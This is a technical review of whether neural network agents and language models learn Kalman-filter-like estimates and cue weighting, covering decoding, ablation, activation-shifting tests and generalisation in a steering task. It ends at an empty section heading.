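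These results don't show that the agents' gains varied, because both models assumed a varying gain. Testing that would require comparing the Kalman filter with a model that has a fixed learning rate. Elapsed time could also explain the apparent effect of uncertainty. The filter's variance for a machine depends on when the agent last picked that machine, not on the payoff, so an agent that preferred machines it hadn't tried for a while would also seem to have an uncertainty bonus. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by making one machine's payoffs noisier than another's, so that machines last picked at the same time differed in uncertainty.

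### Transformers, language models and learned filters

A transformer can look back over all its earlier inputs each time it makes a prediction, instead of carrying a summary from step to step. Akram and Vikalo (2024), in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, trained transformers on randomly generated linear systems, with new dynamics and noise levels in every example. They then kept the parameters fixed and gave the model up to 40 measurements from a system not used in training. With enough measurements, its predictions came close to those of a Kalman filter built for that system.

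Akram and Vikalo normally included the dynamics and noise levels in the transformer's input. When they left out the noise levels, its accuracy hardly changed, and they suggest that it may have inferred them from the measurements. But the noise levels may not have mattered much. The measurements had an average error variance of 0.0125, while each step of system noise added about 0.1 to the variance of the predicted measurement. In a typical system, a Kalman filter would therefore attribute about 90% or more of each innovation to the state, and a filter that assumed average noise levels would lose little accuracy. A better test would include systems in which measurement noise dominates.

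Leaving out the dynamics as well greatly changed the transformer's predictions for systems with eight state variables. They then most resembled those of a simple gradient-descent method that ignores the dynamics. For systems with two state variables, the transformer's predictions still approached the Kalman filter's.

State-space models such as Mamba, a recurrent network whose update rule depends on the current input, look more like filters. Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, argue that a simplified version can represent a Kalman filter with a time-varying gain. Their proof that training would find this solution assumes that the network is expressive enough and that training reaches the best possible parameters. The argument also relies on the gain settling quickly to a constant value, as it does when the noise stays the same,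 so it offers little guidance about a gain that has to keep changing.

*Model-Free Neural Filtering* (Liu, Walker and Jain, 2026) compared six kinds of neural network with classical filters on five nonlinear systems. Each network had about 100,000 parameters and learned from 20,000 sequences, with the true states as feedback. The classical filters were given each system's equations and noise levels. The table shows the typical error (lower is better) for the EKF, an LSTM and Mamba-2.

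| System | EKF | LSTM | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object re-entering the atmosphere | 5.29 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Target tracked by its direction alone | 309 | 188 | 178 |
| Lorenz 96, a chaotic system | 0.049 | 0.119 | 0.052 |
| Pendulum with several links | 0.080 | 0.356 | 0.092 |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | 0.29 | 11.4 | 5.7 |

The EKF was far more accurate than every network on the quadrotor, but less accurate than all of them on the first two systems. The networks output a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty, and Liu and colleagues did not measure how the networks weighted their sources.

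Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, measured weights in nine language models that accept images. The models judged quantities such as the ratio of two line lengths from a text version, an image or both. Ma and colleagues calculated the weight on the image by comparing the models' answers to both versions together with their answers to each alone, much as in a cue-conflict test. When they blurred the image in the line-length task, many of the models gave it less weight.

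Accurate models didn't always weight their sources well. In a task about distances in a maze, GPT-5 Mini had an error of 0.01 from the text and 0.2 from the image, on a scale where always guessing the middle of the range scores 1. By the inverse-variance rule, the image should get a weight of about 0.0025, yet it pulled the model's answers away from the nearly perfect text estimate. Llama-4 Maverick was more accurate with both text and image than the best weighted average of its text-only and image-only answers. A nonlinear model fitted its combined answers better than any weighted average did, which suggests that a single weight can't describe how it combined the two sources.

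### A steering task to separate the three abilities

Zhang and colleagues' steering task could test for all three abilities with a few changes. It would require new agents, since the existing ones never had to change their weights. The main change is to vary the noise in the flow from trial to trial. With the prediction noise kept at 40 cm/s, an observation noise of 20 cm/s makes the best weight on the flow 0.8, and an observation noise of 80 cm/s makes it 0.2. (The noise in turning would change in proportion.)

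The reward would encourage agents to adjust their weights. On a trial with noisy flow, an agent that kept its weight at 0.8 and aimed for the centre of the zone would miss about a quarter of the farthest targets, compared with about one in forty if it used a weight of 0.2.

Some agents would have an extra input that shows the noise level, much as the number of triangles does for a macaque. Adding 20 cm/s to the flow readings on a few test trials, as in the stopping test described earlier, would show how much weight they give those readings. After two seconds, an agent that adjusts its weight should stop 32 cm early if the flow is reliable and 8 cm early if it isn't. An agent with a fixed weight would stop equally early in both cases.

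Other agents would have no such input, but they could still work out the noise level from the gap between the flow reading and the commanded speed. This gap has a standard deviation of 45 cm/s on trials with reliable flow and 89 cm/s on trials with noisy flow. Half a second provides ten such gaps, five for forward speed and five for turning, which is typically enough to favour the true noise level by more than 20 to 1. A good estimator would start with a weight of about 0.3 on the flow reading and, over the first half-second, move towards 0.8 if flow is reliable or 0.2 if it is noisy. The experimenter could detect this change by shifting the flow readings only early or only late in the trial.

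A useful control is to swap the two noise levels between trials, so that the prediction noise is 40 cm/s and the observation noise 20 cm/s on some trials, and the reverse on others. Agents with the extra input should still switch between weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Agents without it cannot detect the swap, so the best they can do is weight the two sources equally. If their weights still appeared to switch, the measurement would be faulty.

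Some trials would include a landmark, a single reading of the agent's position at an unpredictable moment, to test whether the gain follows the agent's own uncertainty. The landmark's error should be about 10 cm because position errors in this task are small. With an error of 30 cm, the landmark would get a gain of only 0.07 after two seconds with reliable flow. The reward zone would also have to be much smaller than 65 cm, or the gain on the landmark would barely affect the reward.

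The table gives the best gain on such a landmark for an agent that drives straight ahead, knows the noise level and weights the flow correctly. The position error is the standard deviation along the direction of travel.

| Noise in the flow | Time before the landmark | Position error | Gain on the landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm/s | 0.5 s | 4 cm | 0.14 |
| 20 cm/s | 2 s | 8 cm | 0.39 |
| 80 cm/s | 0.5 s | 8 cm | 0.39 |
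| 80 cm/s | 2 s | 16 cm | 0.72 |

The experimenter would shift the landmark reading 10 cm forward and measure how much earlier the agent stops. The differences are only a few centimetres, but simulated trials take little compute, and 10,000 per condition would be enough to detect them. Experimenters should also report how often the behaviour appears across random seeds, as Ghosh and Butler recommend for neural network models.

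An agent with a fixed gain on landmarks would respond equally in all four conditions. If the gain depended only on elapsed time, the agent would respond equally under reliable and noisy flow, both at 0.5 s and at 2 s. An agent whose gain depends on its own uncertainty would respond equally after 2 s of reliable flow and after 0.5 s of noisy flow, because its position error is 8 cm in both.

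## Reading and altering the estimate inside the network

In the tests so far, experimenters infer an agent's estimate from its performance or from where it stops. With access to the trained network, they can also look for the estimate in the network's activity, then change that estimate to see whether the agent steers differently.

### Decoding position

At each step, the modular actor's LSTM outputs 128 numbers, and none of them comes with a label such as "distance travelled". Zhang and colleagues looked for the agent's position in these numbers with a linear decoder, which estimates each coordinate as a weighted sum of the units' activity:

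decoded x = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₂₈h₁₂₈

They recorded the activity and the agent's true position while trained agents steered, and found the weights by ridge regression:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀS

Each row of X contains the activity of all the units at one step, and the same row of S contains the true coordinates at that step. With λ = 0, this is ordinary least squares. But many units carry nearly the same signal, so least squares can give them large weights of opposite sign that fit one set of trials closely but predict others poorly. A positive λ keeps the weights small. Zhang and colleagues chose λ from 0.1, 1 and 10 by cross-validation.

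Zhang and colleagues fitted the decoder on 70% of the trials and tested it on the other 30%. Splitting the data by trial matters because successive steps of one trial are so alike that a decoder tested on steps from its own training trials would look too accurate. The decoding error, which is the distance between the decoded and true positions averaged over steps and trials, was small for all the trained agents in the ordinary task. The researchers treat this error as a measure of how accurate an agent's belief is, including when they change the joystick gain.

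More flexible decoders can recover more information, but they may do some of the calculation themselves. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on more than two million simulated poker hands. A linear decoder identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, with about 80% accuracy, and a small neural network did so with about 98%. A small network trained to read the player's chance of winning made predictions that had a correlation of 0.59 with estimates from simulated games. Kamel and colleagues conclude that the transformer had developed its own representation of hand strength. However, the chance of winning was easiest to decode from the early layers, which are closest to the cards, so the decoder may have calculated part of it.

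### Position and estimated position

Zhang and colleagues fitted their decoder to the agent's true position, not to the EKF's estimate or uncertainty. Such a decoder can succeed on any network that tracks position reasonably well, however the network weights the flow and the commands.

Suppose that forward position has a standard deviation of 100 cm across the test data. After two seconds of driving, a perfect reading of the agent's estimate would explain 99.4% of the variance in true position if the agent had the right weight on the flow (an error of about 8 cm), and 96.8% if it ignored the flow (18 cm). Fitting the decoder to the EKF's estimate instead hardly helps. Filters with gains of 0.8 and 0.2 typically disagree by only 12 cm after two seconds, so an exact copy of one filter's estimate would explain about 98.6% of the variance in the other's. (These figures, like the others for the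 steering task in this section, are calculations from the published equations.)

A more demanding test is whether the network makes the same errors as the filter. The experimenter knows the simulated agent's true position and can subtract it from both the decoded position and the EKF's estimate. If the EKF places the agent 10 cm too far forward on some trial, a network that estimates the same way should too. The test needs the true position because no network could predict the filter's error from the flow readings and commands alone. If one could, subtracting the predicted error would make the filter more accurate, but on a straight path the filter is already as accurate as possible.

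For an agent that drives straight ahead with a weight of K on the flow, each step adds an error to the estimated speed of

−(1 − K)·η + K·ζ

where η is the error in the movement and ζ is the error in the flow reading. This gives the correlation between the agent's errors and the EKF's under the default noise:

| Agent's weight on the flow | Correlation with the EKF's errors |
|---|---|
| 1 (flow only) | 0.89 |
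| 0.8 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 0 (commands only) | 0.45 |

These correlations are much further apart than the percentages of variance were. A weight of 0.6 also gives a correlation of 0.89, so the experimenter would need to compare the network's errors with those of filters that use other gains too. The decoder must be precise, because if it adds random errors of 10 cm to an estimate that is off by 8 cm, the correlation falls to 0.62 even for a network that matches the EKF exactly.

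The readout fallacy remains a problem, because the correlation would also be close to 1 if the network only stored flow readings and commands and the decoder combined them into an estimate.

Decoding the EKF's uncertainty would be even less informative in this task. The variance of its position estimate depends almost entirely on how long the agent has been moving and along what path, so a decoder could recover the variance from a network that tracked only time and position.

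### Information about beliefs

Lambrechts and colleagues compared hidden states with the full belief instead of the true state. They trained networks by Q-learning, in which the network learns the value of each action and the agent picks the action with the highest value. They tried five recurrent architectures, including the LSTM, and throughout training they measured the mutual information between the hidden state h and the belief b:

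I(h; b) = average of log₂ [p(h, b) / (p(h)·p(b))]

Mutual information is an average over hidden states and beliefs that occur together. It is zero if the two are unrelated, and one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question with even odds. Mutual information is hard to calculate for long lists of numbers, so Lambrechts and colleagues trained another network to tell whether a hidden state and a belief came from the same moment or were paired at random. That network's score gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

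In one environment, the T-Maze, the agent learns at the start whether a treasure lies up or down, walks along a corridor and must turn the right way at the end. With a corridor length of 50, there are 102 equally common combinations of agent position and treasure position, so the mutual information can't exceed log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. When 30% of moves went in a random direction, the best agents had at least 4.5 bits.

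The total doesn't show which part of the belief the network has kept. An agent that knew its exact position in the corridor but had forgotten where the treasure was would still have log₂ 51, or 5.67, bits of information, but it would turn the wrong way half the time.

A second environment, Mountain Hike, is more like the steering task, because the agent has to combine its movements with its observations. It climbs towards a summit with imprecise steps and observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. The exact belief is intractable, so Lambrechts and colleagues approximated it with a particle filter. In a harder version, where the agent starts facing an unknown direction, its reward rose sharply as the mutual information increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

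Across the two environments and their variants, the correlation between mutual information and reward ranged from 0.53 to 0.82. Both rise during training, which would produce some correlation by itself. But architectures that earned less reward, such as the LSTM in the T-Maze, also had less information about the belief.

Lambrechts and colleagues then added up to four variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward, and gave the agent a noisy observation of each. During training, the networks gained information about the relevant part of the belief and lost information about the irrelevant part. Both changes continued long after the agents had found the best policy. The best way to track each irrelevant variable is a Kalman filter whose gain, calculated from the published noise levels, settles at 0.62. So reward training can work against Kalman-like estimates of variables that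 don't affect reward. The loss was far from complete, though. In the T-Maze with four irrelevant variables, the networks still had more information about those variables than about the maze.

High mutual information between a network's hidden state and the belief doesn't prove that the network updates a belief at each step. The belief follows from the history, so a hidden state that stored the whole history would have as much information about the belief as possible. However, the networks came to discard irrelevant information, which counts against pure storage.

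### Networks that only predict reward

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, studied networks that predict reward but take no actions. The networks learned from temporal-difference errors, as the critics in the steering task did. The main task comes from experiments on mice, in which a drop of liquid arrives 1.2 to 2.8 s after an odour. The drop always comes in one version of the task, but in the other it doesn't come on 10% of trials, so a mouse that has waited for a while can't tell whether the drop is late or isn't coming.

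In the second version, a Bayesian observer's probability that no drop is coming rises from 10% at the odour to about 21% after 2 s, 70% after 2.6 s and 100% after 2.8 s (calculated from the published settings). The full belief consists of 25 probabilities and also covers how much time has passed since the last event.

For each version, Hennig and colleagues trained 12 networks of 50 recurrent units, then fitted a linear decoder to the 25 probabilities. The table shows how much of the variance in the beliefs the decoder explained on new trials (R²).

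| Version of the task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward always comes | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Reward fails on 10% of trials | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The networks had to output only one number, the expected future reward, so training didn't directly require them to encode 25 probabilities. They didn't encode the whole belief, as the decoder still missed at least a third of the variance. Networks with only two units also learned to predict reward accurately, although their activity was noticeably less like the belief. An agent can therefore predict reward accurately while encoding much less than the full belief.

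Hennig and colleagues also compared how the network's activity and the belief change when nothing happens. After an odour with no reward, the belief in the second version returns to its resting state ("waiting for the next odour") after 14 steps of 0.2 s. After a reward, it does so in about 10 steps, the shortest gap between trials. In every trained network, activity took longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, as it should. Activity after an odour also took longer to settle in every network trained with guaranteed rewards than in any network trained with occasional failures, which were the only networks that had needed to return to rest without a reward.

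### What untrained networks can do

The R² of about 0.4 before training shows how much a decoder can extract from a network that has learned nothing. Hennig and colleagues found that it can extract far more if the random weights have a suitable scale. They kept the recurrent weights of such networks fixed and trained only the final output. These networks predicted reward nearly as well as fully trained ones, and a linear decoder could read beliefs from them too. Only their dynamics distinguished them from trained networks. Their activity took about 200 steps to settle after an odour, compared with 15 for the belief, and the activity took about as long to settle after a reward.

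Random networks can do this because their activity contains traces of recent inputs, which fade at different rates. A decoder can combine these traces into many different quantities, including a belief. In an untrained LSTM whose forget gates are all near 0.5, the trace of a flow reading halves at each step, so only about a thousandth remains after ten steps. A simulated network has no noise of its own, so a regression can amplify even that. Hennig and colleagues therefore added noise to each unit before decoding, equal to 5% of the unit's normal variation. The ridge penalty also helps because it discourages huge weights.

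In their main text, Zhang and colleagues compare decoding errors only between trained agents. A useful baseline would be an untrained LSTM that receives the same flow readings and commands while a trained agent steers. If a decoder could read the agent's position almost as accurately from the untrained LSTM, the trained agents' small decoding errors would be little evidence of what they had learned.

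Another safeguard is to decode in both directions. According to Lambrechts and colleagues, Mikulik and colleagues did this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), using agents that faced a new task, drawn at random from a set, in each episode. Mikulik and colleagues could map the agents' hidden states onto the internal summaries of Bayes-optimal agents, and the summaries onto the hidden states, with little error. The mapping from summaries to hidden states is much less likely to work for an untrained network. Different histories can lead to the same belief but produce different activity in a random network, so an experimenter can't predict the activity from the belief. The equivalent check for the steering agents is to measure how much of the LSTM's activity an experimenter can predict from the EKF's estimate and the target's position.

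### Decoding a rival's estimate

In *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference*, Schwarcz, Bauer and colleagues (2025) used several such controls on agents that learned to act for reward. Each trial of their task begins in an unsafe state and switches to a safe one at an unpredictable moment. The agent receives a "go" or "no-go" signal at every step and earns a reward only if it acts when the state is safe. The signal is always "go" in the safe state, but it is sometimes "go" by mistake in the unsafe state. The probability of such a mistake, θ, occasionally changes without warning. A long run of "go" signals could therefore mean that the state is now safe or that the signals have become less reliable, and the agent has to estimate both the state and θ from the same signals.

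Ten LSTM agents with 100 units each learned to earn almost as much as a Bayes-optimal agent. That agent acts when its confidence that the state is safe reaches a threshold, which depends on its estimate of θ. Schwarcz and colleagues fitted linear decoders to several quantities:

| Quantity decoded from the trained networks | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal agent's confidence minus its threshold | R² = 0.993 |
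| Output of a simpler rival that keeps running averages | R² = 0.84 |
| True value of θ | R² = 0.92 |
| True state (safe or unsafe) | 90% correct |

The comparison with a rival is useful because a decoder that could read out anything would have done equally well on both. It also makes sense that the optimal agent's output was easier to decode than the true state, because that output depends only on signals the network also received, while those signals leave some doubt about the true state.

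The component of the trained networks' activity that tracked θ also rose after a "no-go" signal, which running averages can't explain, because a running average of "go" signals falls. A Bayesian agent raises its estimate of θ at that point, since the "no-go" signal proves that the state is unsafe and that any "go" signals just before it were mistakes.

When Schwarcz and colleagues left the recurrent weights at random values and trained only the output, the decoders still worked almost as well, with 89% accuracy for the state and an R² of 0.91 for θ. Yet these agents performed poorly, and even acted sooner when the signals were less reliable, when they should have acted later. Their activity stopped distinguishing between values of θ after several "go" signals in a row, which is when an agent has to decide whether to act. Accuracy averaged over all steps hides this failure. In the steering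 task, the equivalent moments are the last few steps before the agent stops, so the decoding error there matters more than the average over the trial.

### Removing units

Decoding can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Orhan and Ma's networks, for instance, kept information about reliability even when the task didn't require it. One way to test whether a network uses the information is ablation, which means silencing some of the units and measuring how much performance drops.

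In *Predictive pursuit emerges in high-dimensional recurrent neural networks*, Redman, Dinc and colleagues (2026) tried this on networks that chase a moving target around an arena 1 m wide. Each network receives the starting positions of the pursuer and target, then the target's velocity at each step, and outputs the pursuer's velocity. On average, 36% of the units were tuned to the target's direction relative to the pursuer. Removing the most strongly tuned units harmed performance significantly more than removing the same number at random, and removing the most weakly tuned units harmed it less.

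This is good evidence that the networks relied on those units, but weaker evidence that they relied on the units' information about direction, because ablation removes everything a unit does. Strongly tuned units may also be more active or have stronger connections, so removing them might do more damage whatever they encoded. Redman and colleagues point out that only two outputs control movement, so any disturbance to the network's activity can directly change the pursuer's behaviour. A stricter control would remove untuned units with similar activity and connection strengths.

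The ablations also don't show how a network weights noisy sources, because the networks received the target's exact velocity. The networks also learned by supervised training rather than from reward.

In the same study, Redman and colleagues trained networks with restricted connections, which reached the target nearly as accurately as the others. A linear decoder could read the distance to the target from all the networks, but it could accurately read the positions of the pursuer and the target in the arena only from the less restricted ones. A network can therefore chase well without a good record of where it is in the arena. In the steering task, too, the reward depends only on the agent's position relative to the target, which the EKF tracks. Zhang and colleagues decoded the agent's position relative to its starting point, so decoding its position relative to the target might come closer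 to the estimate the agent uses.

### False belief geometry

A network's activity can also have the geometry expected of a belief without representing one. A belief about three possibilities corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one possibility and the centre represents equal odds. The general shape, with one corner for each possibility, is called a simplex. Earlier researchers found such shapes in small transformers trained on sequences from random processes with hidden states. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for them in Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on ordinary text.

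A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a model's activity as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Levinson grouped 16,384 such features by the similarity of the directions in which they affect the activity, then fitted a simplex to each group. Thirteen of the groups looked promising.

But a group of features can fill a triangle without representing a belief. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact. If one feature is active in formal text, another in casual text and a third in instructions, they may cover a triangle even though the model doesn't estimate how likely each kind of text is. In that case, the best single feature should predict the model's next word as well as the position in the triangle does, whereas if the triangle represents a belief, the position should predict better.

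Five of the 13 groups passed this test on at least one of two sets of samples, one from near the corners and one from the interior, but only two passed on both. Levinson also made groups from randomly chosen features, and three of these looked enough like simplexes to go through the same test. None of them passed. (One table caption in the paper states that one did, but the values in the table show otherwise.)

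Levinson then pushed the model's activity towards a chosen corner, and another language model judged whether the text that followed fitted that corner's description. The eight groups with clear enough descriptions scored between 0.12 and 0.42, and the three random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36. Only one of the eight did better than the best random group. An intervention that changes behaviour in the expected direction is therefore weak evidence unless a sham intervention has less effect.

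### Shifting the estimate

The EKF allows a sharper test because it predicts the size of the change in centimetres. If an experimenter alters the hidden state so that the decoded position moves 20 cm forward, an agent that steers by that estimate should stop 20 cm sooner. If it stops in the usual place, the decoder has found information that the agent doesn't use.

The decoder's weights W also determine which change to make. To change the decoded variables by Δs, the experimenter adds

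Δh = W(WᵀW)⁻¹Δs

to the hidden state. Here Δs would be 20 cm for forward position and zero for sideways position, heading and the target's coordinates. This is the smallest change in activity that has exactly the desired effect on the decoder.

The filter's equations also predict how long different changes should last:

| Change to the estimate | Predicted effect on stopping |
|---|---|
| Forward position, +20 cm, early in the trial | 20 cm early |
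| Forward position, +20 cm, late in the trial | 20 cm early |
| Forward speed, +20 cm/s, for one step | 2 cm early |
| Heading, 10°, with 200 cm still to go | About 35 cm to one side |

A change to the estimated position should persist because no observation of position corrects it. A change to the estimated speed should affect only one step because the filter estimates speed again at each step. A change to the estimated heading should cause a larger error the farther the agent still has to travel. An agent that replayed a memorised sequence of moves would show none of these effects.

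An LSTM passes both its output and its memory cells to the next time step, so a change to the output alone might fade within a few steps even if the cells hold the estimate. The experimenter should fit the decoder to both and change both. Even the smallest change could also produce a pattern of activity that never normally occurs. One alternative is to copy the whole hidden state from another moment when the target, heading and speed were the same but the decoded position was 20 cm farther forward.

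As controls, modeled on Levinson's random groups, the experimenter would make changes of the same size in random directions and along the weights of a decoder fitted to shuffled positions. These changes might scatter the agent's stops, but they shouldn't consistently move the stops 20 cm closer to the start.

A constant-gain filter would show the same effects as the EKF, as would any other agent that integrates its velocity correctly. The experimenter can measure the weight on the flow by combining this test with false flow readings. If the readings are 20 cm/s too high for 1.5 s, an agent with K = 0.8 will estimate its position 24 cm too far forward. Subtracting 24 cm from its decoded position should cancel the error and make it stop in the right place. An agent that relied on the flow alone would need a correction of 30 cm. Unlike a regression on the decoded position, this test avoids the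 readout fallacy because it depends on what the agent does with its estimate.

The same method could measure a changing gain in agents trained to use occasional landmarks. A filter that corrects its position estimate with a gain of K removes a fraction K of any existing error. In the modified steering task described earlier, the best gain for a landmark that appears after 2 s is 0.39 if the flow is reliable and 0.72 if it is noisy. If the experimenter moves the estimate 20 cm forward just before the landmark appears, the agent should stop about 12 cm early with reliable flow and about 6 cm early with noisy flow.

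## What the match predicts when conditions change

An agent that weights its sources as a filter does should also make the same mistakes. The filter's equations can therefore predict where a trained agent will stop in conditions it didn't encounter in training, including those where it should miss. Zhang and colleagues tested their agents in two altered versions of the steering task, one with a stronger joystick and one with sudden pushes. They froze the networks' parameters so the agents couldn't learn the new conditions from reward.

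### Forecasting the overshoot

Suppose the joystick becomes n times as strong. A command that used to produce a speed of v now produces nv, but an agent that assumes the old joystick gain still predicts v. Apart from noise, the flow correctly reads nv. The agent's estimate of its speed is then

(1 − K)·v + K·nv

which is a fraction K + (1 − K)/n of the true speed. With a doubled joystick gain, an agent with K = 0.8 senses 90% of its speed, and an agent with K = 0.2 senses 60%.

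If the target is 300 cm ahead, the agent with K = 0.8 estimates that it has arrived after travelling 300/0.9 = 333 cm. This is 33 cm too far but still inside the reward zone, which extends 65 cm past the target, to 365 cm. The agent with K = 0.2 stops after 300/0.6 = 500 cm, two metres past the target. The table gives the same calculation for other weights and joystick gains.

| Weight on the flow | Stops at, 1.5× gain | Stops at, 2× gain | Stops at, 4× gain |
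|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignores its commands) | 300 cm | 300 cm | 300 cm |
| 0.8 | 321 cm | 333 cm | 353 cm |
| 0.5 | 360 cm | 400 cm | 480 cm |
| 0.2 | 409 cm | 500 cm | 750 cm |
| 0 (ignores the flow) | 450 cm | 600 cm | 1,200 cm |

The forecast assumes a straight path, no noise, and an agent that stops exactly where it believes the target to be. Turning adds to the error of an agent that relies on its commands, because the turning gain doubles too. An agent that means to turn 30° on the spot turns 33° with K = 0.8 and 50° with K = 0.2. Noise has a smaller effect. Zhang and colleagues scaled both noise levels up with the joystick gain, and at full speed this noise scatters the stopping points of an agent with K = 0.8 by about 10 cm.

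The forecast also leaves out the difficulty of controlling a fast vehicle. At four times the normal gain, a full push of the joystick moves the agent 80 cm in a single time step. Even an agent that knew its exact position would have to slow down in time to stop accurately.

### Stronger joysticks

Zhang and colleagues ran each kind of agent for 8,000 trials at 1.5 times the training gain and 8,000 at twice the training gain. For comparison, they replayed the actions each agent had used to reach the same target in the ordinary task. A replay overshoots as badly as an agent with K = 0. All the agents did better than the replays, though to varying degrees, so even the holistic agent made some use of the flow.

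Agents with modular critics made smaller errors than those with holistic critics, and the fully modular agent made the smallest, about the same size as the monkeys'. The filter predicts this order from the earlier noise tests, in which agents with holistic critics gave the flow too little weight. After the longer training, Zhang and colleagues raised the joystick gain to between three and four times normal, and the modular agent still did best.

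Part of this advantage may come from where the modular agent stops, not from weights. It tends to stop near the closer edge of the zone, which leaves it more room to overshoot. Suppose two agents both have K = 0.5, and one aims for the centre of a target 300 cm away while the other aims 50 cm short. With a doubled gain, the first stops at 400 cm and misses, while the second stops at 333 cm and earns its reward.

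The same thing happened with the monkeys. Alefantis and colleagues found that their monkeys travelled on average 82% of the distance to the target at the normal gain, 93% at 1.5 times that gain and 109% at twice that gain. For a target at 300 cm, they would stop at 246, 279 and 327 cm. The monkeys were about as accurate with the doubled gain as with the normal one, because their usual undershoot cancelled most of the overshoot.

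We can estimate how heavily the monkeys weighted the flow from how much farther they travelled when the gain increased. Doubling the gain increased their distance by a third, as it would for a filter with a fixed weight K of about 0.5. At 1.5 times the gain, the equivalent weight is about 0.6. People, whose distances hardly changed, behaved like a filter with K = 0.9. These weights are calculated from the published averages, on the assumption that neither species relearned the joystick.

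Alefantis and colleagues had monkeys practise each gain in blocks of 500 trials and measured their compensation on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). With the doubled gain, compensation was already 0.64 in the first 20 trials, when the monkeys had had little time to relearn the task, compared with 0.67 over the whole block.

### Pushes

In the second altered task, a push adds to the agent's speed and turning speed for one second, rising to a peak and then fading. The peak is at most 200 cm/s forwards or backwards and 120°/s to either side. The maximum forward or backward push moves the agent about 100 cm, and the maximum turning push rotates it about 60°.

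The commands contain no information about a push, so the agent can detect it only from the flow. A filter adds a fraction K of the push to its estimate and misses the rest. After the largest forward push, an agent with K = 0.8 is 20 cm farther on than it estimates, and an agent with K = 0.2 is 80 cm farther on. After the largest turn, their heading errors are 12° and 48°. With 200 cm still to travel, these errors put the agents about 40 cm and 160 cm off course.

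Zhang and colleagues gave the agents the same targets and pushes as the monkeys. Agents with modular critics made errors about as large as the monkeys', while agents with holistic critics made much larger ones. Alefantis and colleagues reported that their monkeys stopped an average of 71 cm from the target when pushed and 55 cm away when not. If they had ignored the pushes, their average error would have been 87 cm. People compensated more fully than monkeys, and the pushes hardly increased their errors.

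If an agent's estimate misses part of each push, larger pushes should lead to larger errors in the position decoded from its network. Zhang and colleagues correlated the total push on each trial with the error in the decoded stopping position. A negative correlation means the estimate lagged behind the push.

| Critic | Forward pushes | Turning pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic (two agents) | −0.67, −0.69 | −0.30, −0.31 |
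| Modular (two agents) | −0.42, −0.30 | −0.26, −0.19 |

An agent that used only the flow would follow a push completely, so its correlation should be close to zero. The remaining correlations for agents with modular critics therefore suggest that their commands still had some influence. But a push can produce speeds of up to 400 cm/s, far above those in training, and an LSTM whose signals saturate would underestimate those speeds even if it ignored its commands.

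The slope would be more informative than the correlation. A filter misses a fraction 1 − K of every push, so the slope should be −0.2 for an agent with K = 0.8 and −0.8 for an agent with K = 0.2, regardless of the scatter. Zhang and colleagues fitted such slopes and again found that agents with modular critics were less affected. But they fitted the decoder to pushed trials, so the decoder may have corrected part of the agent's error.

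### Does a better estimate explain the better steering?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the modular agent's success to the accuracy of its belief. In both altered tasks, smaller decoding errors went with more accurate stops, both across agents and across single trials of one agent. Monkeys show a similar but weaker link. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues decoded the distance to the target from neurons in the monkeys' parietal cortex, and the decoding errors had an average correlation of 0.29 with the stopping errors. When the decoded distance was too short, the monkeys tended to stop too soon.

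For the stronger joystick, though, the decoding error doesn't measure how wrong the agent is about its position, because Zhang and colleagues fitted a new decoder for each joystick gain. The code in Zhang's tutorial does the same. At the doubled gain, an agent with K = 0.2 that has travelled 300 cm estimates that it has travelled only 180 cm. A decoder fitted at that gain learns to divide the agent's estimate by 0.6, so the decoding error doesn't include the agent's 120 cm error.

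The remaining error comes from noise and is about 15 cm for K = 0.2 and 10 cm for K = 0.8 at full speed. If the decoding error grows by much more than this, the network probably also encodes position less accurately for some other reason. An agent that overshoots also travels farther and accumulates more noise, so bad steering can increase the decoding error. A better test would be to fit the decoder at the training gain and apply it unchanged at the doubled gain. For 300 cm of travel, the decoder should have errors of 120 cm for K = 0.2 and 30 cm for K = 0.8.

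The evidence from pushes is stronger, because the pushes differ from trial to trial and no single rescaling can remove their effects.

### Generalisation follows the training noise

The best evidence that the weights matter comes from the 16 combinations of training noise described earlier. Zhang and colleagues tested agents trained under each combination on two altered tasks, one with a doubled joystick gain and one with pushes. Modular agents did best when the flow had been the more reliable source in training, less well when the two sources had been equally reliable, and worst when the commands had been more reliable. Agents that relied more on the flow coped better with both altered tasks.

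The filter predicts this order. With a doubled gain, an agent that aims for the centre of a target at 300 cm stops inside the zone only if the weight K is at least 0.64. The best K is higher than that in all six combinations where the flow was more reliable (the lowest is 0.69), and 0.5 or less wherever the two sources had equal noise or the flow was noisier. The filter makes no prediction for the noiseless combination, where any weight is right.

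Holistic agents relied on their commands even when the flow was more reliable, and they coped poorly in some of those combinations. The longer training corrected their weights and improved their performance in the altered tasks, though they still did worse than modular agents.

Besides changing the weights, training with a noisy joystick gives the agent practice at correcting for small, unpredictable pushes, which occur in every trial. An agent trained with a perfect joystick has never moved in a way it didn't command. Some of the benefit of training with noise may come from this practice.

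### The case for ignoring commands

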